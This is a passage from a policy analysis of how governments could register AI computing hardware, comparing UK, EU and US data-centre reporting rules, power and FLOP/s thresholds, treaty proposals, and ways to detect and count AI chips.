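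An AI developer that rents 400 kW in each of ten buildings of that size has 4 MW in total, enough for about 2,900 H100s. If the developer linked the sites well enough to train one model, the chips could perform about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than three times the EU AI Act's threshold. All ten operators report, so the register includes all of the developer's capacity, but it doesn't name the developer because the developer accounts for only 8% of each building.

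The regulator would have to ask about tenants. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since all ten buildings are already above it. Adding together the sites that one company operates wouldn't help either, because the buildings may have ten different operators.

The UK scheme would not require operators to list their tenants at first. According to the UK government's policy paper, operators will give Ofcom their name, address, contact details and nominated representatives. Ofcom will also be able to demand further information to check that operators are meeting their duties. Ministers may add other categories of information later through secondary legislation, so they could require a list of tenants without a new act.

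Operators will need much of that list anyway. Business Quarter reports that after a serious incident, operators will have to identify and contact the customers likely to have been affected. An operator who can do that within days can also give Ofcom the name and contracted power of each large tenant once a year. But this would identify only the company that rents the space, so if that company is a cloud provider, its customers would still be missing.

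### Who counts as an enterprise

The UK bill treats a 9 MW enterprise data centre more leniently than a 1 MW colocation site because an outage at the enterprise site mainly affects its owner. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026), the minister said the aim was to cover the sites whose disruption could do the most harm without burdening small operators.

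The government's own example fits this reasoning poorly. Its policy paper describes two data centres that served a National Health Service trust and failed in the July 2022 heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. If the trust ran them only for itself, they were enterprise data centres, very probably smaller than 10 MW. Existing cyber security rules cover health services, so the trust may already have had duties under them, but no similar rules cover a company that trains AI models.

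The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's explanatory notes set out the enterprise test. A person must own or manage the data centre in connection with an undertaking (a business or other organised activity), and the data centre's sole purpose must be to provide IT services for that undertaking. If an AI developer let a university keep one rack in its 9 MW hall, the hall would therefore seem to lose its enterprise status and become subject to the 1 MW threshold. It could leave the scheme once the university moved out.

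A developer that uses the hall to run a chatbot for paying customers is a harder case, because the hall could be said to serve those customers as well as the developer. It would still have a good claim to the 10 MW threshold, even with millions of users. A bank's data centre also runs the website where its customers check their balances, and the enterprise category would be nearly empty if that disqualified it. A cloud company that rents out the machines themselves would have a weaker claim.

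The developer could also rent the same 9 MW hall from a colocation company that continues to run the building. The colocation company would then have to register, and Ofcom would receive its details, not the developer's. Applying the 1 MW threshold to enterprise sites would therefore put the developer on Ofcom's list only if it ran its own hall.

### Tenants' data in the EU scheme

Regulators applying the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive (EED) ask building operators about equipment that belongs to their tenants. Jay Dietrich, research director for sustainability at the Uptime Institute, describes the first round of reporting in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025), drawing on conversations with operators and industry associations.

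One colocation operator told him that several large cloud companies and enterprise clients had refused contract clauses requiring them to supply equipment data. Some tenants believed, wrongly in his view, that compliance was entirely the operator's job. Several of the large cloud companies also refused to report to the EU database themselves, and told their colocation operators not to report on any building where the cloud company was the only tenant.

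These refusals remove the entries that would be most useful for AI oversight. A company that rents a whole building has much more reason to keep the building's total secret than one of fifty tenants would, because the total is that company's own figure. Companies that rent whole buildings are also among the most likely to fill them with AI servers.

The tenants had some grounds for concern. The Commission insisted that its database was secure and confidential, but the Netherlands had passed a law requiring publication and posted all its operators' 2024 forms online. Operators feared that other countries would do the same. The Commission's promise of confidentiality protects tenants less if each national government can make its own rules about the same data.

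Some of the reported figures were probably wrong. Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, told its tenants to report their servers' transactions per second per watt, but the regulation requires transactions per second. Suppose a tenant has 100 servers that each handle 10,000 transactions per second on 500 watts. The correct total is 1 million transactions per second, but adding up the per-watt figures, 20 for each server, gives 2,000. Equinix also asked for the capacity of disks inside servers, although the storage indicator covers only dedicated storage equipment. When tenants report through their landlord, one mistake in the landlord's instructions can cause errors in the figures of every tenant who follows them.

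Another operator said it was considering a general letter asking tenants for their data, hoping nobody would reply. Dietrich attributes the remark to frustration, but it also reflects operators' incentives, since they gain nothing from collecting these figures and risk annoying their customers.

Governments were also slow. By the end of January 2025, most member states had not completed reporting for 2023. Three had not appointed the representative through whom operators access the database, and 21 had not passed the national legislation needed for reporting. These figures count countries, so they don't show what share of operators reported. They also describe an early stage of the scheme, and missing legislation is easier to fix than tenants' refusal to answer.

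### How many operators have an inventory

Even a willing tenant can report its equipment only if it has a record of it. Globus Studio's *Navigating the Complexities of IT Equipment Capacity* gives figures from a survey of IT operators:

| Survey question | Share of operators |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory detailed enough to calculate equipment capacity | One third |
| Can match the inventory to the equipment in each facility | 30% |
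| Collect the CPU part numbers and core counts needed for server capacity | 27% |
| Collect data on storage capacity | 53% |
| Believe they could set up a suitable system within a year | 68% |

Globus Studio does not name the survey, but it is probably the Uptime Institute's IT and Power Efficiency Survey, which asked about the same subject and had more than 500 respondents in July 2023. The institute's *Tracking of IT equipment varies widely and often falls short* (2023) concluded that many operators would struggle to comply with rules on reporting IT energy and carbon. The institute offers the detailed results only to subscribers, so it is not certain that they match Globus Studio's percentages.

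These numbers probably overstate the problem for AI hardware. A company with thousands of ordinary servers, bought over ten years by different departments, can easily lose track of some. But an eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its owner usually has to account for it to an insurer or a lender. A cloud provider can't bill customers for chips unless it knows which ones they used. The 30% figure is the most worrying for a register, because a company may know what it owns but not which building each machine is in.

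### Reporting by whoever runs the equipment

Dietrich proposes that whoever operates the IT equipment should report its server, storage and network capacity directly to the national or EU database, rather than through the colocation operator. Each IT operator would report under a unique anonymous identifier and break down the total by data centre, each of which would have its own anonymous identifier. Building operators would still report on the building, including its power and cooling.

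The duty would start at a minimum amount of installed equipment, which Dietrich suggests setting between 100 and 250 kW. The developer with 400 kW in each of ten buildings would have to report under any minimum in that range, and all ten entries would carry the same identifier, so the regulator would see one holder with 4 MW. A 250 kW minimum would exempt every tenant in the fifty-tenant building.

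He does not specify whether the minimum applies to each site or to the company's total. A tenant with 80 kW in each of thirty buildings has 2.4 MW in total, enough for about 1,700 H100s, but would file nothing if the minimum applied to each site. The total is the better basis for an AI register. With newer hardware, the lower figure in the range would also cover a university with a single GB200 rack.

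If the building operator and the tenants both report the same 5 MW, a careless analyst could double count it as 10 MW. The regulator can avoid this by keeping the two sets of figures separate and checking one against the other. Suppose a 5 MW building has one tenant with 1.5 MW, three with 400 kW each, and 46 with 50 kW each. If the reporting minimum is 250 kW, the four larger tenants should report a total of 2.7 MW, leaving 2.3 MW for the small ones. If 2.7 MW is left over instead, one of the 400 kW tenants may not have filed.

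For this check to work, Dietrich's proposal would have to require equipment operators to report power as well as capacity, and building operators to list their larger tenants. Without those lists, nobody would know whom to ask about the missing 400 kW. The figures would never match exactly, because tenants rarely install enough equipment to use all the power they have contracted for.

Double counting could also happen among the tenants. If a finance company owns a set of servers, a cloud provider maintains them and a developer rents all their capacity for three years, all three might claim to operate them, or none might. The rule needs to name one of them, and the cloud provider is the sensible choice here because it knows the chip models and locations and will still have the machines when the developer leaves. If two companies still reported the same chips, the regulator could use serial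 numbers to find the duplicates.

Having each company report on its own machines would increase the number of reports. The 5 MW building now produces one report and could produce up to 20 more with a 250 kW minimum, or up to 50 more with a 100 kW minimum. But reporting on one's own machines is much easier than collecting figures from reluctant customers. A tenant with space in ten buildings would also send one return to a regulator instead of answering ten landlords who may interpret the rules differently. Companies without a usable inventory would have the most work to do, though most operators in the survey thought they could build one within a year.

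Direct reporting solves tenants' most immediate confidentiality problem, because the landlord never sees what they have installed. An anonymous identifier may be enough for an energy regulator, but an AI regulator needs to know whose servers they are. If nobody could connect the identifier to a company, officials could see that one holder had 4 MW in ten buildings but would have no way to contact it. A public authority would therefore have to keep the key linking identifiers to companies, with strict limits on who could use it and a ban on publication that binds every member state.

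Anonymity would also be weak for the largest tenants. If a company has told investors that it rents a whole building, anyone who recognises the building knows who the tenant is. An identifier can hide medium-sized tenants from the public, but large ones would have to rely on the database staying private. A database listing the locations of all the large collections of AI chips would also attract spies and thieves, so its security matters even to companies whose locations are already known.

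### Possession in the 2024 US proposal

The United States once proposed basing the reporting duty on who held the hardware rather than on the building. A draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, would have required reports from anyone acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). The rule measured a cluster's size by computing capacity and network speed, not megawatts. It would also have covered companies that carried out very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version.

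Reporting by possession would have covered few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is a heavy load compared with an annual energy form, but all the companies were large technology firms, and they would also have had to answer detailed questions about model safety and security.

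BIS's reporting schedule would have suited AI hardware better than the EU's annual returns do. Companies would have reported every quarter and included anything planned for the next six months. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. A company that rented a large cluster from February to May would not appear in an inventory taken each 31 December, but it would have had to report to BIS if renting counted as possession.

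BIS did not define possession, which is a serious gap for shared data centres. Core Scientific, CoreWeave and a customer with exclusive use of the chips for years could each plausibly count as possessing the same cluster. All three might report it, or each might assume another had. The draft also did not require cloud providers to name their customers.

A rule based on buildings works better here because each building has an operator the regulator can find, and because the rule covers everyone on the country's territory. The BIS draft instead applied to US citizens and residents, entities organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals located in the United States. Under that wording, a foreign company that kept its own servers in a US colocation site might have had no duty to report, while a US company would have had to report a cluster abroad.

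Confidentiality was stronger than in the EU scheme. The Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on, prohibits disclosure of the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. No state government could have published the forms as the Netherlands did. The content was weaker, because the draft's required questions were about models and omitted the location and total computing power of each cluster, which the order called for. BIS could have added questions about both.

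### What cloud providers could add

A cloud provider can see how much computing capacity a customer rents from it across all sites. If the developer with ten sites rented everything from one cloud company, that company could file a single report listing the developer's name, the number and type of chips, the sites, the dates, and whether a private network linked the machines. The company could do this without looking at what the developer is computing.

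However, customers often use several providers. Suppose the developer rents 1.6 MW from one company and 2.4 MW from another. If providers had to name only customers above 3 MW, neither would name this one. The threshold for naming a customer therefore has to be well below the total that interests the regulator. Providers also need to use a common identifier, such as a company registration number, so that officials can add up the reports. Officials would also need to know which companies belong to the same group, or a customer could divide its rentals among subsidiaries.

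The report should give the peak number of chips as well as the total use. Renting 2,900 H100s for 90 days and renting 725 for 360 days both come to 261,000 chip-days, but the first customer had four times as much computing capacity at once. The report should also identify customers who resell capacity. Otherwise a small cloud company that rents from a larger one would look like a major AI developer, and the developers it serves would not appear in the report.

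In the UK, the Information Commission would collect this information because it regulates cloud providers, while Ofcom would collect the building data. The bill makes it easier for regulators to share information with each other and with other public bodies, which could allow officials to match a customer's rentals with the buildings where the chips are. But both regulators would need to ask for the same site identifiers from the beginning, because a cloud region is hard to match to a street address afterwards.

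## Thresholds set in computing capacity

A register of AI hardware could set its threshold in FLOP/s instead of megawatts. Operators would then never have to report a hall full of disk drives, however much power it drew. An exempt operator would lose its exemption if newer chips raised its computing capacity past the threshold, even if its power draw stayed the same. The United States adopted a threshold of this kind in October 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later.

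### The US order and the draft rule

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power to the federal government. The duty covered machines in a single data centre, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The links could be indirect, so if servers A and C each had a fast link to server B, all three counted as connected.

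The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define these conditions and keep updating them, and its own figures applied until the Secretary did so. It used the same figures in a plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. That duty would have applied to runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size. A customer could easily have avoided being reported if they rented a slightly smaller cluster. At 40% of peak speed, a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster takes 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a cluster with a tenth less capacity takes 32 days.

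The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies that officials had identified as developing or planning to develop large models. A company that owned a large cluster but only rented it out may never have received it.

BIS published its draft rule in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. It kept the 10^20 figure but raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It also excluded sparsity, a technique that doubles advertised speeds by skipping zeros. In a note, BIS followed the usual industry convention of counting the multiplication of two numbers and the addition of a third as two operations. Otherwise, an operator could have counted them as one and halved its declared capacity.

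The draft's higher link-speed threshold probably made little difference, because hardly anyone had the 320,000 A100s needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. Nvidia's A100 servers typically had 200 Gbit/s ports and its H100 servers had 400 Gbit/s ports. Neither text specifies whether the threshold applies to each port or to a server's total. A cluster of A100s would have met the order's threshold but not the draft's if ports were counted separately, and both if each server's eight ports were added together.

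Leaving out the single-data-centre condition mattered more. A company with 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at each of two linked campuses did not have to report them under the order but could have had to under the draft. But the draft still required "data center networking", and the company could have argued that fibre between two cities did not qualify.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, but it counted models and clusters together, so the estimate doesn't show how many companies had a cluster of this size. Cost alone would have kept the number small. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, and a cluster at the threshold had about half the capacity of Colossus.

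The duty to report clusters ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, three months after the comment period on the draft closed. The draft also relied on the Defense Production Act, but it took its thresholds and the instruction to collect the data from the order.

Ansari considers the order proof that governments can administer reporting based on computing capacity, but accepts that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rules. Even the claim that governments can administer such reporting seems too strong for clusters, because the government ran one survey, aimed at model developers, and never operated the quarterly system it had proposed.

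### The hardware behind 10^20 FLOP/s

At the H100's peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold corresponds to

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The chips alone would draw about 71 MW, at 700 W each. The rule of thumb of 1 kW per chip gives roughly 100 MW, but the IT load is closer to 150 MW when complete servers and the network are included. Newer hardware needs much less power for the same computing capacity.

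| Hardware and number format | Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s | Approximate IT load |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 320,000 | 290 MW |
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 150 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 40,000 | 85 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 60 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 14 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 4-bit | 2,900 | 7 MW |

A fixed computing threshold therefore keeps the amount of computing that an operator can hold without reporting constant, whereas a fixed power threshold lets a site of the same size hold more every year. The sites that reach the computing threshold get smaller as hardware improves. If 16-bit computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the IT load at the threshold falls by 23% a year and halves in a little over two and a half years. At that rate, a threshold that took 150 MW of H100s to reach would take about 11 MW of new hardware ten years later.

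A threshold set in computing capacity suits a regulator concerned with what a given amount of computing can do. As hardware becomes denser, however, the threshold covers more small operators, who have fewer staff to handle reporting. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the list of operators would still be short. Colossus 1 and 2, New Albany, Prometheus and New Carlisle each have at least twice that capacity, but they belong to only four companies. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the power needed to reach the threshold falls from 1.5 MW with H100s to about 0.1 MW in a decade, and many universities could afford a site of that size.

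### A cluster of 60,000 H100s

Biden's order didn't say which number format companies should use to calculate their computing capacity, as the trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted the week he signed it. Companies could have used 64-bit, 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and shorter formats give higher figures. The publication thought 16-bit was the most likely, because AI companies usually quote 16-bit figures.

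For a company with 60,000 H100s in one data centre, the choice decides whether it has to report.

| Way of counting | Capacity in operations per second | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4 × 10^18 | No |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 5.9 × 10^19 | No |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 2.4 × 10^20 | Yes |

The draft rule excluded both figures with sparsity but did not specify whether to use the 16-bit or 8-bit figure. On the more natural reading, the company would have had to report, because "theoretical maximum" implies the fastest format and "for AI training" limits the choice to formats that developers can train with, which include 8-bit.

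Nvidia gives a 4-bit training speed for Vera Rubin. If that speed counts under the same reading, the threshold falls from 25,000 of these chips to 2,900, or 40 racks. A chip maker could then bring many more companies under the rule by introducing a faster format, even if few developers used it. Naming one format in the rule avoids this, but if the rule counted only 16-bit operations, a manufacturer could design a chip that was slow in 16-bit and very fast in 8-bit. Its customers could then train large models without coming near the threshold.

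### Peak speed, intended use and links

Lawmakers also have to choose between a cluster's peak speed, which is its theoretical maximum, and the speed it achieves in practice. Both US texts used peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a company would need about 250,000 H100s to achieve 10^20 FLOP/s, two and a half times as many as it would need to reach that figure at peak speed. Peak speed is the better basis for a register, because anyone can work it out from the number of chips and the manufacturer's data sheet. Only the company running the job knows the achieved speed, which depends on the model, the software and how well the engineers have tuned them.

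The words "for training AI" are ambiguous in another way. They could describe the arithmetic, which would limit which number formats count, or the cluster's purpose, which would exclude clusters that only run finished models. A company serving a chatbot with 120,000 H100s would exceed the threshold on the first reading and fall outside it on the second. A register of capacity should include those chips, because they could start a training run as soon as the company took them off customer work.

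How a rule treats links between machines determines which machines it adds together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which governments would ban large training runs and monitor every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Its treatment of links is much stricter than that of the US texts. The order required all of its conditions to hold at once, while the draft treaty would count chips together if they met any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or they are networked to work on the same jobs. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore form a 24-chip cluster even if nobody had connected them.

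The stricter wording closes a gap in both US texts, under which a company could have split a large cluster in two, joined the halves with a link just below the speed threshold, and reported neither. At 300 Gbit/s, the exchange in the earlier trillion-parameter example would take 53 seconds instead of 20, which would slow training but not prevent it. But the stricter wording also causes a problem in shared buildings, where three unrelated tenants with one server each would form a covered cluster that none of them controls.

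Scher and colleagues add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes across all the chips, to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small groups of machines. The limit mainly affects older hardware. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s exceed it, although together they have about as much computing capacity as five H100s.

### Comparing units

The number of chips is the simplest unit, and an inspector can check it by walking through the hall. But a Vera Rubin chip does about 13 times as much 16-bit computing as an A100, so a limit of 10,000 chips represents far more computing capacity for Vera Rubin chips than for A100s. The count also depends on how the rule defines "chip", since a Vera Rubin rack has 72 if the rule counts packages and 144 if it counts the pieces of silicon inside them.

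H100-equivalents account for differences in chip speed and are easy to picture. They still depend on the number format used to compare chips. The H100 will seem an odd reference once nobody uses it, but that does no more harm than measuring engines in horsepower.

Total processing performance (TPP), a unit from US export controls on AI chips, tries to remove the format problem by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers:

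TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 494.5 trillion of these steps per second in 16-bit, without sparsity, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit it performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. If the US threshold had been 1.6 billion TPP, which is 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit, the company with 60,000 H100s would have been below it in either format, with 0.95 billion TPP.

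TPP works less well for chips whose speed more than doubles when the bit length is halved. A Vera Rubin chip has a TPP of about 64,000 in 16-bit and 140,000 in 8-bit or 4-bit. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit or 15,824 TPP. These are the same for an H100, but one Vera Rubin chip equals 4.0 H100s by the first definition and 8.8 by the second. Exceeding the 16-H100 limit therefore takes four Vera Rubin chips by the first definition and two by the second. The draft adds up a cluster's capacity in TPP, so the two-chip threshold probably applies. A rule that used TPP would work best if it took each chip's highest value across formats, because operators then couldn't choose which format to count.

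For operations already performed, the draft treaty counts either the total in the format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't halve the count by switching to 8-bit and claiming that each operation is worth half a 16-bit one, or lower it by using 32-bit, which needs fewer operations.

### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that only four set numerical thresholds. The other four focus on how to check compliance. The four with thresholds are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). The last limits only the total FLOP in a training run, to 10^25, so it has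 no row in the table.

| Capacity threshold | Proposed by, and for what | H100s | IT load with H100s | IT load with Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 23 kW | 10 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues, licence | 100 | 150 kW | 60 kW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre, licence | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10,000 | 15 MW | 6 MW |
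| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre, ban | 100,000 | 150 MW | 60 MW |

The highest threshold is over 6,000 times the lowest, but this ratio overstates the disagreement because a ban and a monitoring duty serve different purposes. The thresholds for monitoring or licensing differ by a factor of up to about 60. Aguirre's licensing threshold is the closest to the EU and UK power thresholds. A facility at that threshold would draw more than the UK's 1 MW if it used H100s, but less if it used Vera Rubin hardware. The 16-H100 limit corresponds to 23 kW, which is less than a twentieth of the EU's 500 kW, the lowest threshold in those schemes.

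Each of these three proposals also limits the total FLOP in a training run, and the two kinds of limit are connected:

time to reach the FLOP limit = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP/s × utilisation)

Aguirre and Miotti both require licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below Aguirre's licensing threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need nine and a half months to perform that many operations, while one just below Miotti's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need nearly eight years. Under Aguirre's threshold, someone could therefore secretly reach the training limit with a single cluster that needs no licence. Under Miotti's, this would be impractical without combining several clusters.

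Scher and colleagues explain their limit of sixteen H100s in the same way. That many chips, running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where their monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where their ban begins. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore easily evade the monitoring but would take a long time to violate the ban. The researchers also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They call their numbers best guesses, and consider lowering the limit to eight H100s if sixteen proves too high.

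### Evidence from satellites and electricity records

Power thresholds have an advantage in enforcement because a large power supply is hard to hide. If an operator fails to report, outsiders can still look for its grid connection, cooling equipment and waste heat.

There is little evidence on how well satellite detection works. Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW rests on a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In its test, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible below that size, and intelligence agencies may do better.

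The physical explanation makes the result more believable. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI data centre can fit on roughly 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out. At 1 MW, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A different cooling design could make even a large site harder to identify.

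Scher and colleagues reach a similar limit by judgement instead of testing. They think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Under their timetable, governments would therefore register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, but would have until the second year to find all those with 16.

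These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records also help identify data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. A large, steady load is therefore a reason to visit a site, but it doesn't prove that the site is used for AI. An operator that generates its own power would not appear in the utility's records.

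A computing threshold becomes harder to check this way as hardware becomes more efficient, because a cluster at the threshold draws less power. A cluster at the 10^19 FLOP/s threshold of Miotti's proposed ban draws 15 MW with H100s, which should be visible to satellites, but 6 MW with Vera Rubin, which may not be. Reaching the old US threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 60 MW of Vera Rubin racks. At current rates of improvement in 16-bit arithmetic, that power would fall to 10 MW in about seven years. If 4-bit operations count, it is already below 10 MW.

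Even at a site that inspectors have found, power is a poor guide to the computing inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers estimating how many operations chips have performed by measuring their power draw over time and multiplying it by their energy efficiency. But efficiency changes with power level, temperature and wear, and the paper warns that it is not straightforward to work out. Measuring only the chips' power removes the error from cooling and other equipment, but it requires access to the servers, and someone with that access could count the chips instead.

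### Counting chips

Measuring capacity in any of the computing units requires a count of the operator's chips by type. That count can be converted to FLOP/s, H100-equivalents or TPP if the chips' peak speeds are known, as they are for chips on general sale. For a chip that a company designs for itself, Baker and colleagues suggest testing it against a reference chip or, for more precision, removing its layers and scanning the circuits.

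According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), countries could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. A network of servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its responses, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. That would avoid most visits, but each chip would need a secret key that its owner could not extract, and current chips probably aren't secure enough against a government that wants to cheat.

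The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how detailed an inventory would have to be for governments that don't trust each other. The inventory would list the location, type, quantity and network links of all chips in covered clusters, with serial numbers where available. Governments would have to update it every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop an operator from getting below the threshold by calling some chips spares. A domestic register could require much less detail, because a national regulator can demand invoices and fine companies that lie.

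Ansari observes that the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on companies' own figures and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. H100s already contain counters that record the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed these for finding faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Tamper-proof versions would take chip makers 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Such counters would help to enforce a limit on training runs, but a capacity threshold doesn't require them, because a register of capacity needs only the number and type of chips.

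Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and their most important parts, so tracking can start from a few places. It also works when a company spreads its chips over many buildings, whereas a search for large buildings would fail.

Public data already support the argument for tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, while its separate survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips. The survey covered only the largest sites, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that sales records are much better for identifying who holds computing capacity than for locating it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of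 the remaining chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would be enough for ten clusters at the old US threshold.

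## Updating thresholds and combining measures

Better chips make both power and computing thresholds outdated, so lawmakers have to decide who can revise them, how often, and whether to use a second measure alongside them.

### Who can revise a threshold, and in which direction

UK ministers would have the most freedom to change the threshold. The UK government says the scope of the data centre rules will be adjustable "to reflect changes in technology, market dynamics and risk". Denser chips are a change in technology, and the wording allows ministers to move the threshold up or down. But the bill's duties all concern security and resilience. If ministers lowered the threshold to find AI chips, newly covered operators could object that this was never the law's purpose. They would also take on all the bill's security duties, which are far more than a register needs.

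The US plan made the Commerce Department responsible for updating the technical conditions for reporting. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the department said it expected to update them as technology advanced, whenever this was "necessary and appropriate", but it did not commit to a timetable with that phrase. The department's duty to update them lapsed when President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed it.

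EU member states may lower the 500 kW reporting threshold in national law but may not raise it, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a set of questions and answers for operators. They may also add questions to the reporting form, set earlier deadlines and run their own reporting platforms. The EU rules oblige colocation operators to report on their tenants' equipment but don't oblige the tenants to provide the information. Member states can add that obligation.

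A single member state could build much of an AI register without waiting for new EU rules. It could lower the threshold to 200 kW, ask for the number of accelerators and require tenants to supply that number. EUDCA instead urges governments to adopt the EU minimum so that data from different countries are comparable. This would also save operators money, but the comparability argument is fair. If France counted accelerators in facilities above 200 kW and Spain counted none, nobody could add up a company's chips across both countries.

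New South Wales has proposed a threshold that regulations can raise but not lower, the reverse of the EU limit. A bill introduced on 5 August 2026 would let the state's energy minister control which large users can connect to the grid. According to PV Tech's *Australia's data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026), the bill covers facilities whose grid connection can carry at least 5 MW, or a higher threshold that the government sets by regulation. This suits a law that may prohibit connections, since small users know that no regulation can bring them in. An AI register needs the EU arrangement, because its power threshold has to come down.

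### Australia's move from 5 MW to 30 MW

Officials may change a threshold substantially to suit their own purposes. In March 2026, the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the country's main electricity market, proposed raising its threshold for "large" data centres from 5 MW to 30 MW.

The proposed rules cover inverter-based loads, which draw power through software-controlled electronic converters. Data centres are included because their battery-backed power systems use such converters. When the grid voltage dips, the software may switch the whole site to batteries within a fraction of a second, leaving the grid with more power than it needs. The rules would require large sites to stay connected through such disturbances.

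AEMC's *Improving the NEM access standards* (2026) traces the 5 MW figure to guidelines on the strength of the grid's voltage. Network companies had started using it to decide which technical standards a new data centre must meet, although the guidelines weren't written for that purpose. Danne, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres and the grid*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz, note that the figure sat outside the formal rules and that network companies applied it inconsistently. The AEMC wanted a single definition in the rules and a threshold that limited the strictest requirements to sites likely to affect the whole system.

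The draft has three tiers for data centres on local distribution networks. Tier 1 covers inverter-based loads below 30 MW, tier 2 those from 30 MW to just below 100 MW, and tier 3 those of 100 MW or more. In the first two tiers, the network company decides which standards apply, based on the likely effect on other users. In tier 3, all the standards apply automatically. Sites on the high-voltage transmission network already must meet all of them, whatever their size.

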